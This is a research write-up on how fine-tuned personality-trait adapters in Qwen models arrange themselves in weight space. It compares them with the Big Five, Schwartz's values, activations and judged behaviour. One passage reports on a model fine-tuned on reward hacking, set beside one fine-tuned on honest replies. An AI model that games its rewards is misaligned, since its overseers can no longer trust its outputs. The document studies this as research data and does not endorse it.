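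The team initially interpreted the first unrotated factor as the general factor of personality, reproduced in weight space, but rotation considerably weakened that interpretation. The team measured each factor's congruence with an evaluative target, which is 1 for every desirable word and −1 for every undesirable one. The first unrotated factor had a congruence of 0.82, but after rotation no factor exceeded 0.57. A factor that perfectly matched one Big Five target would already have a congruence of 1/√5, or 0.447, because the evaluative target is the sum of the five.

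The change follows from the angles between the five trait directions. Conscientiousness has a cosine of 0.58 with both Emotional Stability and Intellect. Agreeableness has a cosine of 0.42 with Intellect and 0.26 with Conscientiousness. Extraversion's cosine with any other trait is at most 0.23. Principal components must be orthogonal, so they can't separate correlated directions, and the first component combines the ones that overlap. An oblique rotation can give each direction its own factor and represent the overlap as a correlation between factors.

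The deltas for desirable traits have something in common, which can be described as either a single factor or a set of correlated factors. Psychologists debate much the same question about human traits. As in the activation matrices, Intellect is closer to Conscientiousness and Agreeableness than to Extraversion, so the overlap doesn't fit the division between Stability and Plasticity well.

Subtracting the average delta doesn't remove the evaluative contrast. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* compares this subtraction with ipsatising, in which psychologists subtract each person's average answer, and describes it as a correction for evaluative bias. But the list has 46 words at the high ends and 54 at the low ends. A person who favours desirable answers agrees with the first group and rejects the second, so their average hardly changes. With a balanced list, subtracting the average mainly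 corrects for a tendency to agree with everything, which is why the evaluative component was still the largest after centring.

In Qwen3.5-4B, no rotated factor is predominantly evaluative. Competence has the highest congruence with the evaluative target, at 0.32, which is below the 0.447 that a pure Big Five factor would have.

### The same structure in the training text

The deltas could have acquired this structure from their training text. Psychologists developed the Big Five largely from English words for personality, and the teacher that wrote the replies is a language model trained on English. The teacher may therefore have learned the structure from those words and passed it to the weights through its replies.

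The team tested this for the Qwen2.5-3B sweep by repeating the analysis without the fine-tuned weights. They embedded each trait's training replies with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text-embedding model, averaged the vectors for each trait, and calculated the cosines between the 100 averages. The replies were not allowed to name the trait or discuss personality, so the trait words should not have driven the results.

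| Source of the cosines | Same dimension, same end | Same dimension, opposite ends | Different dimensions | Correlation with the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, average removed | 0.375 | −0.343 | −0.014 | |
| Text, preferred replies | 0.897 | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.429 |
| Text, preferred minus rejected replies | 0.544 | −0.247 | 0.111 | 0.826 |

The preferred replies alone are similar for every trait because they all sound like a helpful assistant. Subtracting the rejected replies removes most of this shared style, much as preference training does. The team had predicted that text wouldn't reproduce the opposition between the two ends of a dimension, but it did after this subtraction.

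They then put the text cosines through the same factor analysis as the weights:

| Target | Congruence of the text | Congruence of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 0.772 | 0.714 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| Agreeableness | 0.801 | 0.818 |
| Intellect | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Emotional Stability | 0.593 | 0.704 |
| Mean | 0.731 | 0.750 |

The weights match the Big Five barely better than the text does. Their whole advantage comes from Emotional Stability, for which Goldberg's list is unbalanced. Over the other four traits, the text has a slightly higher mean congruence (0.766 against 0.761). After centring, the text and weight cosines correlate at 0.911. For 100 adapters trained on the same replies for another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the mean congruence was 0.742, again close to the text's 0.731.

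This is probably the most important result for claims about human-like structure. A moderate match with the Big Five, even one far above the control adapters, could arise without drawing on any knowledge of personality in the student model. The shuffled controls can't rule out that the match comes from the training text, because shuffling also destroys the consistent contrast between preferred and rejected replies.

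Still, with a correlation of 0.911, the text leaves about 17% of the variation in the weight cosines unexplained. Little of that is noise, since retraining from another initialisation reproduced the cosines with a correlation above 0.99. The rest could come from what the student already knew, or from details of the replies that a small embedding model misses. The baseline also doesn't isolate the teacher's influence, because the embedding model learned from human writing too.

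Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning on text that reverses the usual pattern, such as replies in which organised characters are always anxious and disorganised ones are always calm. If the deltas reflect only the text, those for Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability should have a negative cosine. If some of the usual positive cosine remained, the student's earlier training would be a likely source. Researchers could also use existing adapters to test whether human correlations still predict the weight cosines after accounting for text similarity.

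### Prompted traits in the same model

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, the 134-trait project, also compares its Qwen3.5-4B deltas with activations from the unmodified model. The team gave the model each trait's constitution as a system prompt, averaged its activations over answers to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without a system prompt. Cosines between the resulting trait vectors correlated at 0.70 with cosines between the deltas.

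The factors also matched. When one set of the traits' coordinates on the five factors was rotated and scaled to best fit the other, the two sets agreed with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.04 for shuffled traits. The correlation between the two spaces was 0.92 for Warmth and 0.81 to 0.83 for the other four factors.

Describing a character to the model in a prompt produces much of the same arrangement, so the arrangement isn't specific to fine-tuning. But the prompts and the training data came from the same constitutions, and shared associations in those texts could have produced the agreement. The agreement therefore doesn't rule out the text baseline as an explanation. The draft recommends repeating the test with independently written constitutions and new questions.

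Gaps among the deltas can evidently be as misleading as clusters. The team found a large empty region and at first thought it might be a disposition that English has no word for, but the finding did not replicate in the prompted activations. In weight space, the centre of the region was 54.8 degrees from the nearest trait, much further than expected for a random direction. In the prompted activations, the corresponding gap was 47.8 degrees, almost the same as the 47.7 degrees of a control with shuffled coefficients. Adapters for three words that seemed to fit the region, "cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant", were 66 to 87 degrees away from it.

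### Schwartz's circle of values

Values offer a sharper prediction than the Big Five. Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle according to how compatible their goals are. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share one segment), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction. People who prioritise one value tend to prioritise its neighbours and give lower priority to the values across the circle. For instance, someone who cares a great deal about power will usually care less than average about universalism.

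If value deltas followed the circle, their cosines would fall steadily with the distance between values around it. For ten equally spaced directions in a plane, each has a cosine of 0.81 with its nearest neighbours, 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81 with those successively farther away, and −1 with the one directly opposite. Deltas wouldn't lie in a plane, so their cosines should be much closer to zero, but they could still fall with distance around the circle.

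A test can use that order alone. Ten values form 45 pairs, with ten pairs at each distance from one to four steps and five pairs at a distance of five. The theory predicts that any closer pair has a higher cosine than any more distant pair, which gives 800 comparisons. About 400 should match the prediction by chance alone. Researchers can shuffle the value names to see how unusual a higher count is. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 ways, so this test can give far smaller p-values than one on five traits.

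People differ in how highly they rate values overall, so psychologists usually centre the ratings by subtracting each person's average before looking for the circle. Subtracting the average delta has a similar purpose, but it gives ten otherwise unrelated deltas a mean cosine of −0.11. Negative cosines between opposite values are therefore weak evidence on their own. The order of the cosines is more informative, because centring lowers the cosines between unrelated deltas of equal length by the same amount.

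The circle could also come from the training data. If the teacher model writes thrill-seeking replies as the rejected examples for security, the security delta will oppose the stimulation delta by design. To avoid this, researchers could use the same value-neutral rejected reply for every value, or contrast each value with the other nine equally often. They would also need a text baseline, because a teacher model trained on text about Schwartz's theory could reproduce the circle in its writing.

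*The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* included some adapters based on Schwartz's values, but the team trained them to test a network that predicts an adapter from text about its trait. Kim and Lee compared the gradients of four values, including honesty and helpfulness. These values are not from Schwartz's ten and have no predicted order around his circle, so the positive cosines between their gradients are not evidence for or against the circle.

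## Whether similar weights mean similar behaviour

A cosine gives every weight equal importance, but a model's output depends far more on some weights than on others. Two deltas can therefore have nearly the same effect even if they are orthogonal, or unrelated effects even if they are nearly parallel. This means a small cosine doesn't show that two traits are independent in the behavioural sense researchers usually intend, for instance that adding one delta won't disturb the effect of the other.

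### The curvature argument

Let L be the loss on some fixed text, g its gradient at the starting weights and H its curvature matrix (the Hessian), which contains the second derivative for every pair of weights. To second order, adding a delta δ changes the loss by

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

If we add δ₁ + δ₂ and subtract the changes that each delta causes alone, the gradient terms cancel. What remains is the interaction between the two deltas:

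δ₁ᵀHδ₂.

If H is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is proportional to the ordinary inner product, so orthogonal deltas don't interact. For any other H, some pairs of orthogonal deltas interact.

For example, a model with two weights might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). If it only receives the inputs (1, 10) and (1, −10), changing the second weight changes the output ten times as much as changing the first by the same amount. If the loss is half the mean squared change in the two outputs, H has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

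| Pair of deltas | Cosine of the deltas | Output changes, first delta | Output changes, second delta | Cosine of the output changes | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | (11, −9) | (9, −11) | 0.98 | 99 |
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | (20, 0) | (0, 20) | 0 | 0 |

The first two deltas are orthogonal, but both raise the first output and lower the second by similar amounts. Each adds 50.5 to the loss, and together they add 200 instead of 101. The other two deltas are almost parallel, but each changes an output that the other does not. Each adds 100 to the loss, and together they add exactly 200.

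In this example, the cosine between output changes shows which pair interacts. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, Jδ lists the output changes produced by a delta δ. H is JᵀJ divided by the number of outputs, so the interaction between two deltas is proportional to the inner product of their output changes. In a real network, this holds only approximately, and only for small deltas.

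*Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) makes the related point that LoRA updates of equal length can change the losses by different amounts if the losses are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In the example, changing the first weight by 1 adds 0.5 to the loss, and changing the second by 1 adds 50.

A condition for adding deltas safely should therefore concern their effects on outputs instead of the angles between them. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, analyse very wide transformers, in which the output is almost linear in the weight change. They arrive at a known condition, weight disentanglement, which requires each delta to change the outputs only for its own task's inputs. The nearly parallel pair in the table meets this condition, so addition can work even when task vectors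 are strongly correlated.

### Cosines and the gain from merging

Model merging provides one test of whether cosines predict performance. Across eight image tasks, Marczak and colleagues found no clear correlation between the cosine of a task's delta with the merged delta and the proportion of the task's accuracy gain that remained after merging. That proportion varied widely between tasks even though their cosines were nearly the same.

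This result applies only to cosines with the merged delta. If the task deltas are orthogonal, each one's cosine with their sum is its length divided by the length of the sum. Eight orthogonal deltas of equal length would therefore all have a cosine of 0.35, regardless of how accuracy changed on each task. The measure could not vary much, and with eight tasks a correlation must exceed 0.71 to reach p = 0.05.

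Their comparison of subspaces is more informative about overlap. The digit and satellite tasks had the most similar updates and gained the most from merging, while tasks that shared little with the others gained the least. Overlap seems to have helped, presumably because similar tasks reinforced each other's useful changes. This may not hold for personality, where a developer might want to combine traits that conflict.

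### Five personality vectors in one model

Sun and colleagues interpreted overlap in the opposite way. The correlation between a delta's scale and its trait score fell from above 0.9 for one delta to 0.575 for five, and they suggested overlap as a possible reason. They built a model for each of the 32 combinations of high and low traits, at four scales, and tried several merging methods. One of these, DARE, sets a random share of each delta's entries (here, half) to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

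| Merging method | Mean correlation over five traits |
| --- | --- |
| Plain addition | 0.575 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.577 |
| TIES-Merging with DARE | 0.623 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.646 |

The drop from 0.9 doesn't establish interference, because the scales ran from 0.1 to 2.0 for single deltas but only from 0.1 to 0.4 for five, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if each unit of scale has the same effect. If low-trait deltas count as negative scales, the standard deviation of the scale falls from 1.20 to 0.27. With the same slope and noise, this alone would reduce a correlation of 0.95 to about 0.57. The actual reduction from the narrower range is probably smaller, because single-trait scores level off near the ends of their five-point range, which makes the slope steeper at low scales.

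Side effects would also lower the correlation. If the agreeableness delta also raises conscientiousness, varying that delta adds scatter to the conscientiousness scores, even when the effects are perfectly additive.

The improvement with DARE fits the redundancy explanation but doesn't strongly support it. Dropping a random half of each delta and doubling the rest leaves the expected inner product unchanged but doubles each squared length, so the cosine halves, for example from 0.3 to about 0.15. The expected second-order interference between the deltas, δ₁ᵀHδ₂, also stays the same. TIES-Merging, which is meant to remove sign conflicts, made almost no difference.

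Sun and colleagues could use their existing scores to test for interference, because their 32 models cover every combination of high and low. They could predict each trait's score from the five signed scales, then check whether adding products of the scales improves the prediction. If it didn't, the narrower range and ordinary side effects would be enough to explain the drop.

The range was narrowed because instruction-following deteriorated when the five scales added up to more than 2. This deterioration is better evidence of a shared component. Five orthogonal deltas of equal length, each at a scale of 0.4, have a combined length only 0.89 times that of one unscaled delta, whereas single deltas did not cause this deterioration at a scale of 2. A component common to all five would have a combined scale of 2. However, Baines and colleagues found a similar limit for adapters that probably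 overlap less, so a large shared component may not be needed to explain the limit.

### From weights to activations

Activations provide a more direct check of whether similar deltas have similar effects. The 134-trait project found a correlation of 0.70 between weight cosines and prompted-activation cosines at layer 16, which the team had chosen in advance, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Activation-space analyses*. None of 2,000 random relabellings matched this correlation. At other layers, the correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.775.

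This agreement depends partly on the words the model generated. Similar prompts lead to similar replies, which produce similar activations. *Activation-space analyses* gives a correlation of 0.385 for activations measured only on the user's question, before the reply.

The team also loaded each first-stage adapter without a trait prompt and measured how it shifted the activations. *What the adapters do to activations* reports a correlation of 0.865 between the adapters' weight cosines and their activation cosines. The correlation was 0.917 on the user's question, where every model processed the same words, so similar replies can't explain it. An adapter moved the activations about as far as the corresponding prompt did, with a median ratio of 1.01.

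Within this set, similar weights go with similar internal effects. This is consistent with the curvature argument, which shows only that the cosine can be misleading. All the adapters came from one recipe and the same starting values of A, which may be why their weight cosines track those effects so well. Across the project's two training stages, which had different starting values, deltas for the same trait were almost orthogonal but still moved the activations in similar directions. Cosines within one matched set can therefore rank pairs by how similar their effects are, but the size of a single cosine is a poor guide to that similarity.

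None of these analyses measured behaviour. Two adapters could shift the average activation in similar directions and still lead the model to write different things.

### Steering and judged behaviour

To test behaviour, the team added factor directions to the unmodified model's weights and had it answer 24 prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on each Big Five trait without being told which direction had been added. The table shows the change in the score for the factor's closest trait at a strength of ±2, which is the length of one first-stage adapter according to *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both* in Personality in weight space. The changes come from the wiki's copy of the project's draft, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026). The last column, from *Behaviour* in Personality in weight space, shows how far that trait's score moved divided by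 the average movement of the other four.

| Factor | Trait scored | Direction subtracted | Direction added | Movement relative to other traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | Agreeableness | −2.1 | +1.5 | 10.1 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | −3.5 | +0.7 | 2.8 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional Stability | −1.9 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | −0.6 | +1.5 | 4.4 |
| Imagination | Intellect | −2.1 | +1.1 | 4.2 |

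All five directions could both raise and lower the expected trait, but Fearful withdrawal changed the other traits almost as much. The unmodified model already scored 5.7 for Conscientiousness and 5.5 for Intellect, leaving more room to lower these traits than to raise them.

In a separate experiment, the team tested whether nearby directions produce similar personalities. They steered the model along 72 directions spread evenly over a sphere in the space of the top three principal components. The angle between two directions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the difference between their judged profiles. Profiles differed by 0.97 points on average for nearby directions and by 2.81 for distant ones. This is good evidence that a direction's position within those three dimensions affects the resulting personality, though a third of the directions made the model repeat itself on at least one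 prompt. The team has since replaced the principal components with factors in its main analysis but has not yet rerun this test.

The result doesn't extend to every pair of deltas. The model fine-tuned on reward hacking and the one fine-tuned on honest replies had deltas 77 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.22, but the judge's scores for the two models did not differ significantly on any Big Five trait. Within the project's trait space, both had moved only about 1% as far as a trait adapter, so most of the angle between them came from changes unrelated to the traits the judge scored.

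Behaviour can also change without the weights taking a recognisable position in the trait space. For example, *Behaviour and interventions* reports that the judge detected a small change in behaviour after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which moved the weights half as far as a trait adapter did.

### Questionnaires and agreement bias

The choice of behavioural test can also hide a relation between weights and traits. The team gave the adapters the 44-item Big Five Inventory as an ordinary questionnaire and compared the results with the judge's scores. Across the 100 marker traits, the correlations were 0.40 for Extraversion, 0.32 for Conscientiousness, 0.04 for Openness and −0.15 for Agreeableness. Questionnaire Neuroticism and judged Emotional Stability are opposite scales, so their correlation of −0.23 is in the expected direction.

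Much of the problem is the models' tendency to agree with questionnaire items. On a scale where 3 is neutral, the unmodified model averaged 4.64 on items worded towards the trait and 2.88 on items worded against it. A model without this tendency would have averaged about as far below 3 on the second group as above it on the first. Across the adapters, the tendency to agree correlated at 0.72 with Neuroticism scores.

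TRAIT, a test of 1,600 multiple-choice items about concrete situations, did much better. It separated the high and low ends of all five traits, and its Agreeableness scores correlated at 0.82 with the deltas' positions on Warmth. Researchers using only the shorter questionnaire might have concluded that the deltas' geometry had little to do with personality. Simple agreement should be less of a problem in Sun and colleagues' interview version, because another model scored the answers.

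### Do the effects of two deltas add?

Even if each direction works alone, their effects may not be additive. *Do the Dials Turn One Thing* tests ten mixtures of Big Five axes, where each axis is the average of the adapters for a dimension's high end minus the average for its low end. Eight mixtures added two or three axes, and two subtracted one axis from another. The predicted change in the five judged scores was the sum of the changes each axis produced alone.

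*Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* reports a median miss of 53% of the predicted effect, about 2.5 times the judge's noise, and counts this as a failed test. That ratio may overstate the failure, because the noise estimate of 0.32 appears to be for a single set of judged scores, whereas the miss for two axes combines at least three. Noise alone would then produce a miss of about 0.32 × √3, or 0.55, and the median miss of 0.78 would be only 1.4 times that.

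The team also rescaled each mixture to the size of a single axis, so an equal mixture of two contained about 71% of each. The wiki's formula predicts the full sum of the two separate effects. If the script used that formula as written, even perfectly additive effects would fall about 29% short of the prediction.

The misses also don't fit the pattern expected from second-order curvature. The interaction should grow with the square of the dose, while the predicted effect grows in proportion to the dose, so doubling the dose should double the relative miss. In the wiki's results, the median relative miss instead falls from 0.60 at a dose of ±1 to 0.51 at ±2, which suggests that noise contributes a good deal at the lower dose.

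According to the project's summary, reinforcing mixtures combine well and opposing ones don't. The evidence is mainly one mixture, Extraversion minus Conscientiousness, which missed the predicted effect by 0.55 to 1.46 times its size. The misses for the other subtraction, Agreeableness minus Intellect, were unremarkable at 0.47 to 0.72, and adding Agreeableness to Conscientiousness missed by 1.84 at one dose. Reversing one delta changes the sign of δ₁ᵀHδ₂ but not its size, so second-order curvature doesn't make subtraction less reliable. The relative miss can still be larger when opposing effects partly cancel, because the miss is divided by a smaller predicted effect.

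*Persona Cartography* reaches a more favourable conclusion, that personality adapters combine approximately additively. In an example almost the same as the 134-trait project's worst mixture, Baines and colleagues combined an extraversion amplifier with a conscientiousness suppressor. Each of these two traits scored close to its level under its own adapter alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

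The two projects therefore conflict less than they appear to. Baines and colleagues' claim is mainly about the traits that the adapters targeted, while the 134-trait project's error covers all five. Both could be right if most of that error is in the other three traits. The adapters also differ. Baines and colleagues trained theirs on constitutions that discouraged changes in other traits, whereas an average of adjective adapters may change other traits more. Reporting the error separately for each trait in both projects would show whether their results for the targeted traits disagree.

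Effects may also fail to add for reasons unrelated to overlap between deltas. *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16* combined trained adapters with trait prompts. For the same trait, the adapter alone moved the activations 0.70 times as far along the trait's direction as the prompt alone. Together they moved the activations 1.18 times as far as the prompt alone, less than the 1.70 times that addition predicts.

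Most of this shortfall appeared only once the model began to reply. For traits from different dimensions, the sum of the two effects differed from the combined shift by 33% on the user's question and by 70% on the reply. Once a reply is in character, the model bases each new word on text that is already in character, so a second influence may have less left to change. Behaviour could therefore saturate even if the underlying changes were nearly additive.

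### Comparing deltas by their effects

Researchers can compare the effects of deltas directly, even when the models' weights don't correspond. Park and Cho (2026) do this in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* for models that score how well an image matches a written prompt. They record how much fine-tuning changes that score for a fixed set of images and prompts. The resulting table has the same shape for every architecture, so they can flatten two tables and compare them by cosine.

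Across six models and eight tasks, the cosine averaged 0.473 for different models fine-tuned on the same task and 0.227 for one model fine-tuned on different tasks. This difference does not hold for every pair, since two satellite-image tasks had a cosine of 0.573. Park and Cho used the tables to transfer pairs of tasks into other models. The transfers kept 80% and 74% of the gains that the receiving model's own tables would have given.

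Nobody seems to have applied this method to personality deltas, but a version for language models would be simple. Researchers could choose a fixed set of prompts, write several replies to each, and record how much each fine-tune changes the log-probability of every reply. They could then compare the resulting lists across initialisation seeds, LoRA ranks and base models. The replies would have to vary on many traits, because researchers can't detect a change in orderliness from replies that differ only in warmth.

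The 134-trait project has a related method that measures how strongly a direction in weight space favours a given reply. For a reply y to a prompt q and a unit direction u, the rate at which the log-probability rises along u is

u · ∇ log p(y | q).

A program can find every rate in a single backward pass, the step that normally computes gradients for training, by attaching one adjustable coefficient to each direction and setting all the coefficients to zero. *Reading a dataset against a direction in one backward pass*, from Personality in weight space, reports that these values agreed almost perfectly with direct measurements (r = 0.9999992). For each direction, the list of rates over a fixed set of replies is the Jδ in the curvature argument, up to a scale factor set by the length of δ.

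The team scored 40 preference pairs from each trait's training data against all 134 adapters. Every trait's data favoured its own adapter most, which is not very surprising because each adapter had been trained on those pairs. The second-place adapters are more informative, as 42% of them came from the same end of the same Big Five dimension, compared with 12% expected by chance. Similar training text could also produce this.

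The team then used the scores to select training data for three target directions. Each new adapter moved more towards its own target than towards the other two. But training lasted only 16 steps on eight prompts, and the team checked the adapters' positions in weight space, not their behaviour.

Another way to compare fine-tuning deltas by their effects is to measure the fine-tuned models' activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes detecting personality changes during training by measuring how strongly a model's activations point along a trait's direction. Measuring every fine-tuned model along the same set of directions would give each a short profile, and these profiles could be compared even when the adapters started from different seeds.

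Comparisons by effect still need to account for a shared component. In the 134-trait project, an adapter's activation shift had a cosine of 0.60 with the prompted shift for the same trait, but also 0.34 with those for other traits. This shared component led to a wrong conclusion when the team gave the model an adapter for one end of a trait and a prompt for the other. The combined model seemed closer to the prompted personality in 16 of 22 cases, but the count fell to 8 after the team subtracted the average shifts.
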